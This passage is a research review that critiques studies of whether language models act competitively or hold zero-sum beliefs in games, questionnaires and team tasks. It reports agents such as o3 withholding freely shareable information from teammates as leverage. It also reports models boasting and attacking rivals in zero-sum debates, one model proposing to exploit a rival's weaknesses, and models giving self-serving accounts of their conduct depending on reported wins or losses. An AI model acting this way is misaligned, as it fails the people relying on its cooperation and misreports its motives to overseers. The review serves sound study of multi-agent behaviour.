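| A | 5, 7 (−2) | 5, 7 (−2) | 5, 9 (−4) |
| B | 4, 2 (+2) | 4, 1 (+3) | 4, 1 (+3) |
| C | 1, −1 (+2) | 2, −2 (+4) | 1, −2 (+3) |
| D | −3, −5 (+2) | −1, −6 (+5) | −3, −4 (+1) |

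The tables' names and descriptions don't all match their numbers. In the "constant gap" table, the lead is constant only among B, C and D, while A puts the model behind. In the "increasing gap" table, the lead widens as the model earns less, although the researchers say it widens as the model earns more. In the "decreasing gap" table, only the choice between A and B trades points against lead, although the researchers describe the trade-off as general. C and D each give the model fewer points than B without a larger lead.

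According to the researchers, Llama 4 Maverick was the most destructive. In the "increasing gap" table, it moved towards options that greatly reduced its peer's points, even when it lost points itself. A model with a competitive aim would do the same, since giving up points in that table does widen its lead. Grok 3 Mini mostly tried to increase its own points, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed their choices in response to the peer's.

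The Qwen model that gave up 4 points did so by switching from A to C after its peer made an aggressive move. The researchers discuss this exchange under the "constant gap" table. In that table, the model could have chosen B and had the same 2-point lead while losing only 1 point, so a wish to be ahead doesn't explain why it chose C. Retaliation or a failure to compare the options might explain it.

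The researchers describe Mistral Small as consistently cooperative because it reliably chose B and gave fairness and mutual benefit as its reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 also chose B and gave ethical reasons, but the researchers conclude that their ethical language may mask competitive positioning. The same choice can't be evidence of cooperation in one model and of competition in the others. B is hardly the cooperative option in the "constant gap" table, where choosing it over A leaves the model with 1 point less and its peer with 5 points less.

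### What the three scores measure

The researchers gave each choice three scores, mostly between 0 and 1. The "self-first" score is supposed to measure how much a model prioritises its own points, but the formula is

(most points available − points taken) / (most points available − fewest points available).

This score is therefore 0 when the model takes as many points as it can, and it rises as the model gives up points. The "gap-focus" score compares the model's lead with the largest lead available, and the "peer-reduce" score measures how much the model's choice lowers the peer's points.

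If the gap were constant, no choice could change the lead, and a high gap-focus score would be meaningless. In the actual table, A scores 0 and the other three options all score 1, so the score records only whether the model avoided A. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 got the maximum of 1.0 by choosing B every time. Mistral Small reportedly had the lowest scores, which would be possible only if it sometimes chose A.

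The scores also change from table to table when the model's choice doesn't. These are the scores for a model that always picks B.

| Score | "Constant gap" | "Increasing gap" | "Decreasing gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-first | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Gap-focus | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Peer-reduce | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The researchers report that models' focus on relative advantage fell in the "increasing gap" table and recovered in the "decreasing gap" table, where efforts to reduce the peer's points peaked. A model that never changed its choice would produce both patterns, so neither is evidence that the models responded to the stakes.

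The models' explanations are more informative than the scores. GPT-5 mini noted that option A would earn it the most points, but rejected A because its peer would get even more. It read the payoffs correctly and aimed to come out ahead, which is a competitive aim rather than a zero-sum belief. In explaining why it chose D, DeepSeek calculated that it would lose 3 points and its peer 4, then mistakenly described the difference as favouring the peer.

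The prompt may have led the models to compete. It described the game as part of a 100-point evaluation, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's response called a small lead "reasonable in a competitive evaluation". A model's rank does matter in most evaluations. The experiment can't show that these models prefer a lead by default, because it had no version in which points were valuable regardless of rank.

### Four envy questionnaires

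The researchers also gave eight models four questionnaires adapted from research on people. The sets of models overlapped only partly. For example, Claude Haiku replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Subject | What the models rated | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Envy in general | 5 statements about trying harder and 5 about resentment | Averages above 4 for trying harder, and about 3.2 to 4.6 for resentment |
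| Being outperformed | 11 statements, from 1 to 7 | Averages from 4.73 to 6.73 |
| Envy at work | 10 situations, as a challenge and as a threat | Patterns unlike people's |
| Comparison with a sibling | 10 traits, from −2 to +2 | Most models rated themselves above their sibling |

When asked about GPT-5 mini being more intelligent, Gemini 2.0 Flash called this "infuriating" and proposed looking for weaknesses to exploit. But the item began "It is hard to bear when", and the prompt asked for a short reflection before the rating. A model could write this by continuing in the item's voice, without having any lasting tendency to undermine other models. On the sibling questionnaire, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most modest of the eight models.

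The researchers' strongest conclusion, that models fail to turn envy into self-improvement as people do, comes from the workplace questionnaire. They base it on correlations averaging −0.80 between models' response patterns and human loadings. Loadings don't measure how strongly anyone holds an attitude, so the result suggests only that the questionnaire works differently in models, which is a reason not to interpret the models' scores. On the general envy questionnaire, the models agreed with the statements about trying harder, which is evidence against the researchers' conclusion.

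None of the four questionnaires includes a question about whether one side's gain must be another's loss. A model could express resentment of a rival's success and still correctly report that it lost nothing as a result.

### Three prompts for the same agents

Instructions can also decide whether models look competitive. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent received a share in proportion to its bid and had to pay the bid. For an agent that valued the whole network at 2,

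payoff = 2 × own bid / total bids − own bid.

If two such agents each bid 0.5, each gets half the network and a payoff of 0.5. This is the selfish equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing only its own bid. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the network, but each payoff rises to 0.9. The game is therefore positive-sum, although the network's capacity is fixed.

The researchers also used a second game, in which agents choose quantities and everyone's return per unit falls as the total rises. They varied the instructions across the two games.

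| Instructions | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Maximise your payoff in this round only | Settled at the selfish equilibrium |
| Maximise your total over all rounds | Changed their choices very slowly, with results that depended on their opening moves |
| Maximise your total, with the shared benefit explained and a cooperative strategy suggested | Moved to the outcome with the highest total |

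The researchers quote the last prompt for the bidding game. It stated that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, the shares would stay the same and everyone would pay less. One agent referred to this "Key Insight" by name in its reasoning. The prompt also instructed the agent to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids from others and punish anyone who exploited it.

According to the paper's abstract, agents tend to cooperate when they have several rounds and know that the game isn't zero-sum. The abstract leaves out how much help they had. The prompt corrected any false belief about fixed totals and also supplied the strategy, so success doesn't show that the agents would have found either by themselves. The selfish result doesn't show a zero-sum belief either, because those agents were told to ignore future rounds and so had no reason to bid less than their best response.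 Under each prompt, the agents behaved roughly as instructed. The middle prompt comes closest to testing their default behaviour, but its results depended too much on chance to show what that default is.

The agents didn't seem to care much about being ahead. In one round, an agent bid 0.1 while the other bid 0.2, which gave the first agent a payoff of about 0.57. If the other agent valued the network equally, its payoff was about 1.13. The first agent kept its bid at 0.1, reasoning that it was still earning more than the 0.50 it had started with. An agent with a strong desire to compete would have objected to earning half as much as its rival.

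Agents also cooperated less when it no longer benefited them. In a ten-round quantity game, two agents started at the selfish equilibrium of 5 units each, for a payoff of 25 each. By round 5, both had moved to 3.75 units, which raised the payoff to about 28. One of them increased its quantity to 4.5 in round 9, and in the last round an agent played its selfish best response, which is consistent with ordinary self-interest when no future rounds remain.

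Yao and colleagues also found that an agent that didn't know the others' valuations assumed they were the same as its own. In the two-issue example, that assumption can cause conflict because the agent misses the best trade. In the bidding task, it helped the agents cooperate, because an agent that expects others to want what it wants can work out that they would all gain from bidding less. The agents stopped cooperating when their valuations were in fact very different.

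### Own share or the other's loss?

Psychologists have a standard test of how people weigh their own points against someone else's. One of its six items lets the chooser take 100 points and give 50, or take 85 and give 15, with other options in between. The second of these costs the chooser 15 points and widens the lead from 50 to 70. The test averages the six choices and converts them into an angle:

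angle = arctan[(average given − 50) / (average taken − 50)].

Someone who always chose the option that put them furthest ahead of the other person would score about −16°, and any score below −12° counts as competitive. Someone who always took the most for themselves, but was generous when it didn't reduce their own share, would score about 8°.

Saponara and colleagues gave this test to eight models, including GPT-5.4, with two prompts and two orders of the options. Every average fell between about 8° and 37°, which is in the self-interested or prosocial range, not the competitive one. The answers were unstable, though, as GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict a person's choice instead of making its own. These results agree with the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), which reports mostly prosocial results from tests of this kind.

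Models can be generous in such tests and selfish in games. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared 15 choice tests with three social dilemmas, using Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They assumed that a model with payoff X and a partner with payoff Y values an outcome at

m[(1 − a)X + aY] − e|X − Y| + gE.

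Here m is the weight on money, a is the partner's share of that weight, e is the dislike of a gap between the two payoffs, and g is the weight on an environmental outcome E. Without an assigned persona, a was about one half in the choice tests, so the models weighted both payoffs about equally. In the games, a was close to zero. In both settings, e was close to zero.

This looks like self-interest without rivalry, but the formula could miss some rivalry. It doesn't allow a to be negative, so a model that wanted its partner to lose would also appear at zero. It also treats being ahead and being behind alike, so a model's liking for a gap when ahead could cancel out its dislike of one when behind. Instructions can easily create an aim that the models don't show by default. When Abels and colleagues gave models a persona that valued inequality above everything, they estimated e at −0.99 on average,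 where −1 is the strongest possible preference for a gap.

Older models also seemed to accept being behind. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses it. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A competitive player should refuse a very low offer, because a tie at zero is better than falling far behind. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT accepted as little as $1 in all 100 simulations. It also reports that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did in the dictator game.

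*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this in Google's Gemma. The model chose as if each point ahead were as bad as losing 0.54 of a point of its own, and each point behind as bad as losing 0.45. People usually dislike being behind more than being ahead. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) found a similar reversal in GPT-4o. By the Gemma estimates, option A in the four-option example would be worth about 4.1 and option B about 2.4, so the model should easily choose A. Several models in *neuralFOMO* preferred B in a similar table, perhaps more because of the evaluation they thought they were in than because of a general preference for winning.

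*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) gives a less favourable estimate. It fitted a weight of 0.21 on the partner's payoff for copies of Llama 3.3 70B with assigned personas, compared with 0.34 for people. But the average weight ranged from 0.00 to 0.39 depending on which personas the researchers paired. The personas differed in their attitude to risk, not in their concern for others, so the weight probably doesn't measure a stable aim of the model.

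### Equal splits that waste joint gains

A preference for equality can also lead a model to accept less. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with three items and two people. The first person values the items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Division | First person | Second person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
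| Item 3 to the first, item 1 to the second, item 2 discarded | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Item 1 to the first, items 2 and 3 to the second | 45 | 65 | 110 |
| Items 1 and 3 to the first, item 2 to the second | 80 | 40 | 120 |

Only the first division is perfectly equal, but it wastes an item and is worse for both people than either of the others. Someone who cares most about equality could still choose it while knowing all the totals. For instance, the first person would prefer 35 each to the 45–65 division, giving up 10 points to avoid trailing by 20, if each point behind bothered them more than losing half a point.

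A preference for equality doesn't always conflict with reaching the best deal. In the earlier two-issue example, the best deal gives both sides 8 points, so a preference for equality gives a model no reason to reject it. If the model settles for 5 points each, that preference isn't the cause. To separate the two explanations, researchers need some cases where the best deal is equal and others where it isn't.

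Hosseini and Khanna asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest division in a series of such problems. In one problem, people proposed the perfectly equal division 32.6% of the time. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. But when the models could choose from a menu of divisions, GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70% of the time in four of them. Llama and Gemini almost never chose it.

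A difference in method probably explains much of this. The models' explanations show that when they had to construct a division, they often gave out items one by one to whoever valued them highly. This tends to produce a high total whether or not the model prefers one, whereas a menu lets it compare whole divisions. In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) had already found a stronger preference for fairness in GPT-4 than in people, but a result from one task evidently doesn't apply to every way of dividing things.

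*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had 20 models assign a long series of tasks to 12 smaller worker models of differing ability. It concludes that most of the 20 strongly favour total output over equality, but their allocations were unequal without being very productive. A simple rule that favoured the most efficient workers scored 122 for efficiency, while the best model scored 69 and GPT-5 scored 44. Some leading models relied too much on the workers' initial ratings and too little on their results, so part of the inequality came from poor judgement. The allocating model received nothing itself, so the test can't show whether it would try to stay ahead.

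### Paying to punish

Models sometimes give up some of their own payoff to make others worse off when someone has broken a norm. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared how people and four models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, punished unfair divisions when punishing reduced their own payoff. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as they had to give up more to punish. The models' rate of punishment jumped when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high. The models were also less sensitive than people to how much they had to give up.

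Punishing a 16–14 split destroys value over a very small inequality. This looks like the spite that *neuralFOMO* looked for if you consider only the payoffs, but it can come from a strict fairness rule. The punisher needn't think the other person's extra point was taken from anyone, or want to end up ahead.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found the same willingness to pay in games where players contribute to a shared fund. Agents bought punishment in a median of 97% of runs, and contributions fell furthest for the models that spent the most on it. Two small Qwen3 models never bought any, and their contributions didn't change. Punishment didn't protect cooperation in these games, but that doesn't show what the models were aiming at. A better test would let a model pay to punish a player who has contributed generously and is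 also ahead. The model should punish that player if its aim is competitive, but not if it is enforcing a norm of cooperation.

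## Do models withhold help from teammates when helping is free?

People at work can often hold a colleague back without losing anything themselves, by not answering a question or not forwarding a file. They also gain nothing, unless they want to stay ahead or believe that the colleague's success is their loss. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put eight language models in this position. Several left teammates without information they needed. Only one, OpenAI's o3, regularly wrote about doing so on purpose, and what it wrote sounded more like bargaining than a belief that one side must lose.

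### A hundred pieces of information

Ten copies of the same model play employees of a fictional company for 20 rounds. They start with ten different pieces of information each, 100 in total, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures. Every agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. Once an agent has all four, it can submit the task, earn $10,000 and get a new task. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can send any number of requests and pieces per turn for free, and they keep a copy of any piece they send.

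An agent's own revenue depends only on the tasks it submits, so a purely selfish agent has no direct reason either to share or to refuse. In a social dilemma, by contrast, an agent gains by not cooperating. Every agent was instructed to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others, so an obedient agent should answer requests. An agent that wants to earn more than its teammates has a reason to refuse, because each task a teammate finishes adds $10,000 to that teammate's total. An agent that wrongly believes its teammates earn at its expense also has a reason to refuse.

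In the best strategy, an agent asks for the pieces it lacks in one round, the others send them when their turns come, and the agent can submit by the next round. Each task takes two rounds, so ten agents working on two tasks at a time can finish about 10 × 2 × 20/2 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this strategy averaged slightly more, 204, because pieces spread among the agents as they play.

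The table shows the tasks each model completed, as a percentage of those 204, in ordinary play and in two other versions of the experiment. The last column shows the share of requests that agents answered truthfully in ordinary play. It can exceed 100% because agents sometimes send pieces that nobody asked for.

| Model | Ordinary play | Requests automated | Replies automated | Requests answered |
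|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 108.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 87.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 65.9% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 77.0% |

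The paper's title suggests that more capable models cooperate less, and o3 did do much worse than the weaker o3-mini. Across the eight models, though, output had almost no correlation (0.16, p = 0.71) with general ability, as measured by a website where people vote for the better of two answers. With eight models, that is too little evidence for a relationship in either direction. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) found a clearer pattern among eleven models in other tasks. The weakest models lost about half of their solo success when they had to coordinate, and the strongest lost less.

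### Automating half of the exchange

Output may be low because an agent didn't ask for what it needed, its teammates didn't answer, or it failed to submit a task it could finish. To tell these causes apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time.

1. In ordinary play, the models decide what to request, which requests to answer and when to submit.
2. With requests automated, software asks every listed holder for every piece an agent lacks, in every round. The models only have to answer and submit. If output stays low, poor requests weren't the main problem.
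3. With replies automated, software answers every request truthfully. The models only have to ask and submit. If output stays low, they lack skill.

With requests automated, o3 completed 15% of the maximum, compared with 95% when replies were automated. It could evidently ask for information and submit tasks, and had trouble only when it had to answer others. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, completing 86% with requests automated and 26% with replies automated, so it was good at answering requests but bad at making them. GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both versions.

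Modest withholding can greatly reduce performance in this game, because a task needs all of its pieces. If an agent lacks all four pieces and each request has a 60% chance of being answered, all four arrive at once only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). If the chance is 95%, they do so 81% of the time.

The two automated versions don't separate unwillingness from inability as well as the researchers conclude. When requests were automated, the researchers attributed any shortfall to withholding, delay or false values, but the agents still had to submit their own tasks. In that version, o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it had every piece, compared with all of them when replies were automated. Automating replies supplies missing information, but it also makes each agent's job much simpler because the agent no longer has to answer anyone.

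o3-mini's results are even harder to explain as unwillingness. In ordinary play, it answered 94.6% of requests and completed half the maximum. Automating its requests should have helped, or at worst made no difference, but its output fell to 17%. It answered fewer requests (76.5%) and submitted only 60.7% of the tasks it could finish, down from 95.4%. A stable wish to withhold information wouldn't explain why it submitted fewer of its own tasks. GPT-5 mini's output also fell, by half, even though it answered a larger share of requests than before.

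Overload is a plausible cause. At the start, an agent lacks about 3.6 of the four pieces each task needs, so the software sends roughly 72 requests in the first round, or about seven per agent. It repeats these requests every round until the pieces arrive, and sends them to more agents as copies of the pieces spread. The researchers could test this by limiting how many automatic requests each agent receives.

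Unanswered requests aren't always a problem, because when several agents hold the same piece, only one of them has to send it. In a later version of the experiment, DeepSeek-R1 completed 166 tasks, 82% of the maximum, while answering only 57% of requests. The answer rates are also uncertain. For o3-mini, an appendix gives 70.5% instead of 94.6% in what appears to be the same set-up, perhaps because the researchers counted differently there.

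### Bargaining chips

Each turn, the agents also wrote "private thoughts", which their teammates couldn't see. The researchers searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They left out phrases such as "wait for", which might only mean an agent was expecting a reply. They also counted market terms such as "trade" and "bargaining position".

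| Model | Thoughts about withholding or leverage | Market terms per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39.3% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.1% | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.7% | 5.2 |
| o3-mini | 0.1% | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0.9 |

One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", while Gemini 2.5 Pro agents wrote about answering requests first to build goodwill. o3, and to some extent GPT-5 mini, seems to have treated a shared job as a market, even though the rules didn't let agents buy or sell anything and promises to swap weren't binding. People often trade valuable information in business, and write about it, so a model could have learned the idea from human text.

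But the prompt may have encouraged it. Yadav and colleagues report that the environment had no financial framing, but every agent saw a "Revenue Board" that listed all ten agents' earnings in dollars. The prompt also warned that agents could alter a piece's value, which would halve the revenue from any task that used it. Both could make anyone more guarded. Still, all eight models saw the same prompt, and o3 used market terms 30 times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

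The thoughts are also uncertain evidence of why the agents acted. The paper describes agents as writing them before choosing their actions, but the response format in its appendix puts the actions first, so the thoughts may be explanations added afterwards. Agents could, however, read them again in later rounds. Agents were also asked for their "complete strategy", which makes strategic language more likely.

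o3-mini's thoughts are evidence against deliberate withholding, since only 0.1% of them mentioned withholding or leverage. The researchers nonetheless class it with o3 and GPT-5 mini as able but unwilling to help, and conclude that the thoughts confirm a deliberate choice. The thoughts didn't come from unusually successful games, because o3-mini averaged just 27 tasks per run in that analysis, compared with 103 in ordinary play.

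GPT-5 mini's behaviour was also too inconsistent to be explained by a fixed competitive aim. It answered every request and completed 66 tasks in ten-round games, but completed only about 75 in 20-round games, where its results varied widely between runs. If it had been competing with its teammates throughout, it should have withheld information in the short games too. Its performance seems to have worsened as the games went on, possibly because the record of past messages in the prompt grew longer.

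Even an agent that really is bargaining need not hold a zero-sum belief. One GPT-5 mini agent proposed a swap because it "meets both our needs", which assumes that both sides can gain. The mistake is making help conditional on a swap. Two tasks require eight pieces, and each teammate starts with 10 of the 100, so the chance that a teammate has none of the eight is about 0.9⁸, or 43%. An agent that helps only in return for something it needs will therefore refuse many requests it could have answered without losing anything.

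The remark closest to a zero-sum belief came from an o3 agent that planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". Senders in this game keep their copy, so the agent didn't need to wait to retain anything. It may have assumed that sending information meant losing it. But the instructions in the appendix use the word "transfer" and never state that the sender keeps a copy, though an agent could work that out by checking its own list after sending a piece. Rerunning the game with a sentence stating this in the instructions would show how much of the withholding came from this misunderstanding.

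### Three remedies

The researchers then tried three changes to ordinary play. In the first, they spelled out the best strategy in three steps: request what you need, send what others ask for, and submit as soon as you can. In the second, they paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. In the third, they hid the other agents' earnings. The table shows the change in completed tasks.

| Model | Explicit steps | Payment for sharing | Hidden scores |
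|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5 mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2% | +1% | +1% |

The payment had its largest effect on o3, which went from 34 tasks to 100. This helps to show how competitive o3 could have been. Suppose an agent values its own revenue plus w times its lead over a teammate. If it sends the last piece the teammate needs, its own revenue doesn't change but the teammate earns $10,000. The sender is worse off by 10,000w, so it should refuse if w is even slightly above zero. With the payment, it gains $1,000 and its lead shrinks by $9,000, for a value of

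1,000 − 9,000w.

This is positive when w is below 1/9. An agent determined to win would still have refused, so the improvement fits an agent that was indifferent to its teammates or cared only slightly about its lead.

Yadav and colleagues call the payment small because it is 10% of a task's value, but if a task needs four pieces from teammates, the senders earn $4,000 in total. The payment raised the proportion of requests o3 answered only from 60% to 69%, but it raised the proportion of finished tasks o3 submitted from 45% to 77%. Perhaps the agents spent less effort on negotiating and more on their work.

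The paper concludes that explicit steps help models that lack skill, and that payments help models that are unwilling. Of the three models it classes as unwilling, only o3 fits this pattern. GPT-5 mini gained more from the explicit steps than from the payment, and o3-mini gained least from the payment. A model that doubles its output when given a clearer version of the same instruction was probably not unwilling to follow it.

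Developers can also reward help during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) rewarded agents for their team's results, and the share of team runs in which an agent planned or offered help rose from 10% towards 60%. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) increased sharing by rewarding useful information.

Hiding only the scores would be the best test of whether agents want to stay ahead, since they can't easily track a lead without seeing the scores. But this change also removed the public system messages and each agent's memory of its earlier thoughts. Those thoughts may have mattered more than the scores, because an agent that wrote about leverage in one round would normally reread that note in the next and might keep bargaining as a result.

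The length of a model's memory alone can change how some models cooperate. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see one past round, but in 25% when it could see 80. Several other models cooperated almost every time, however many past rounds they could see. To test the effect of scores separately, researchers would have to hide the scores but keep the rest of the history visible.

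Information about teammates can also be useful. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) varied who could see whose past actions in groups of ten agents. Seeing more tended to help or make no difference when agents' interests matched the group's, but it spread bad behaviour when agents could gain by free-riding. That might explain why Claude Sonnet 4, which already cooperated well, completed fewer tasks with less information, although its results varied so much that the drop could be due to chance.

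### When the prompt declares a contest

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told agents to beat their teammates, an instruction that agents in the information-sharing game did not receive. They had four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, discuss a task over several rounds. In one version, they told the agents that the discussion was a zero-sum game with a single winner, that the loser would be "removed from the platform", and that completing the task came first.

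The models discussed hard factual questions, open research questions and persuasive essays. Another model rated their contributions for boasting, inflammatory language, attacks on others and flattery, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score for excessive competition. In the table below, quality means the share of correct answers for the factual questions. For the research questions and essays, it means a rating of how well the claims matched online sources.

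| Task | Competition score, ordinary | Competition score, zero-sum | Quality, ordinary | Quality, zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The models boasted and attacked one another far more in the zero-sum version, especially on tasks without a correct answer. Factual quality fell by about half or more on those tasks. The share of debates in which the researchers detected topic drift rose from 15% to 81% on the essay task but fell slightly on the research questions.

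Adding a neutral judge that commented on the quality of each proposal reduced the competition score for essays from 1.18 to 0.71 and raised factual quality from 0.26 to 0.36. However, it lowered accuracy on the factual questions from 0.20 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments led the models to agree too early and stop making the guesses that a difficult search requires.

The prompt set up a contest that only one model could win, so the models weren't mistaken to treat the situation as zero-sum. The results show how a zero-sum instruction can affect a discussion, but not what models assume without one. The prompt also included a threat of removal, so the experiment can't show whether the contest or the threat caused the change.

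Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most helpful teammate in the information-sharing game, and none of its thoughts mentioned withholding or leverage. In the other study's zero-sum debates, however, it was one of the two biggest boasters. A model can evidently cooperate well when instructed to cooperate and compete hard when its instructions describe a contest, so it is risky to call any model competitive based on one task.

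After the debates, the researchers asked each model to explain its behaviour, once after telling it that it had won and once after telling it that it had lost. o3 blamed the rules for its excessive competition 7% of the time when told it had won and 86% of the time when told it had lost. For Claude Opus 4, the share fell from 42% after a reported win to 2% after a reported loss. If a model's account of its motives depends this much on the result, its private thoughts in a team task should also be checked against its actions.

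### Free-riding is a different failure

In public goods games, players help the group by giving up some of their own payoff. *Corrupted by Reasoning* gave each of seven agents 20 tokens per round to keep or pay into a shared fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven agents belong to the same group, an agent gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token it pays in. So it loses about 0.77 tokens for each one it contributes, even though the group as a whole gains 0.6.

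OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering), contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of cases. The study's four conventional chat models, which included GPT-4o, never did. One o1-mini agent correctly explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. That reason doesn't apply to an agent that withholds information it could share for free, because it earns nothing by withholding.

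Whether a model uses extended reasoning no longer predicts whether it free-rides. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including a public goods game, and told each to maximise its own points. In single-round games, the five newer models, including two that don't use extended reasoning, almost always defected. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though it mostly free-rode in the public goods game.

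The researchers also had GPT-5.2, one of the six models, search the models' written explanations for 15 kinds of reasons. Self-interest was the most common, and competitiveness almost never appeared. The models seem to have defected because they were told to earn points and defecting earned more. When the rules let players agree to pay each other for cooperating, the groups achieved 80% of the possible gain from cooperation, up from 7%. Paying o3 to share also helped, but it had much less reason to withhold help in the first place, since sharing was already free.

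### Message boards in late 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the information-sharing experiment with the models of late 2026. The closest study is *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026), which gave five copies of a model eight hidden mathematical functions each. An agent could test each function only a limited number of times before writing code to predict its results. Its instructions mentioned a shared message board but no other agents, and its only stated goal was to maximise its own score.

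The 13 models posted very different numbers of messages when there were eight tests per function and everyone had the same eight functions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run, GPT-6.1 Sol about 28 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon about 29. Claude Fable 5.1 posted about five. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 posted none, and neither did OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

The message board raised Argon's mean score from 0.63 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always predicting the average scores 0.5. Astra and Sol gained about 0.1 each. In one run, an Argon agent asked the others to delay their tests until it had shared its first results, so that they wouldn't all test the same things. Fable agents mostly posted summaries after they had finished, too late to help anyone.

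Agents also shared more when sharing was useful. With 16 tests per function, Sol agents that all had the same functions posted about 32 messages per run after first reading a teammate's message, compared with about eight when they had no functions in common. If the models had treated one another as rivals, we might have expected them to share less when their work overlapped.

The models that stayed silent may not have been withholding help, because nobody had asked them for it. In a second version, the researchers removed the message board and left a file in a shared folder with a request from a fictitious agent for others to share their data. Astra and Sol agents wrote messages in every run with four or eight tests per function. Luna's agents found the request in 149 of 150 cases but never replied.

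Fable agents rarely replied either. In their reasoning, some called the request irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy, which is a sensible reaction to an unexplained file. Others thought that sharing wouldn't improve their own score, which was all they had been told to improve. Neither reason involves a wish to beat the other agent or a belief that its gain would be their loss. But Eichhorn and colleagues never told agents to help the group, so their results can't show whether the newest models would still withhold free information if explicitly told to share it.

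## Does the tendency come from pretraining or later training, and can fine-tuning change it?

A tendency to treat situations as zero-sum could come from the human text used in pretraining, or from the examples and rewards used in later training. Researchers have traced other biases to one of these stages, and have changed models' beliefs, bargaining and cooperation by fine-tuning. They don't seem to have done either for zero-sum beliefs, so any conclusion about those beliefs depends on how similar the other cases are.

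### Three ways to trace a bias

The simplest method is to compare a base model with the assistant its developers made from it, as researchers did with Llama 3.1 70B's questionnaire answers before and after post-training. Base models have no chat format, so researchers have to prompt the two models differently, and any difference in their answers must come from post-training or from the prompting. But the method can't show whether post-training added a tendency or brought out one that was already there.

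To separate those possibilities, researchers can give different base models the same fine-tuning data. Suppose base models A and B each get data sets 1 and 2, which makes four fine-tuned models. If A1 is the bias score of model A after training on data set 1, then

effect of the base model = (A1 + A2)/2 − (B1 + B2)/2

effect of the data = (A1 + B1)/2 − (A2 + B2)/2.

If the bias comes from pretraining, it should vary a lot with the base model and hardly at all with the fine-tuning data. If it comes from the fine-tuning data, it should vary mostly with that data.

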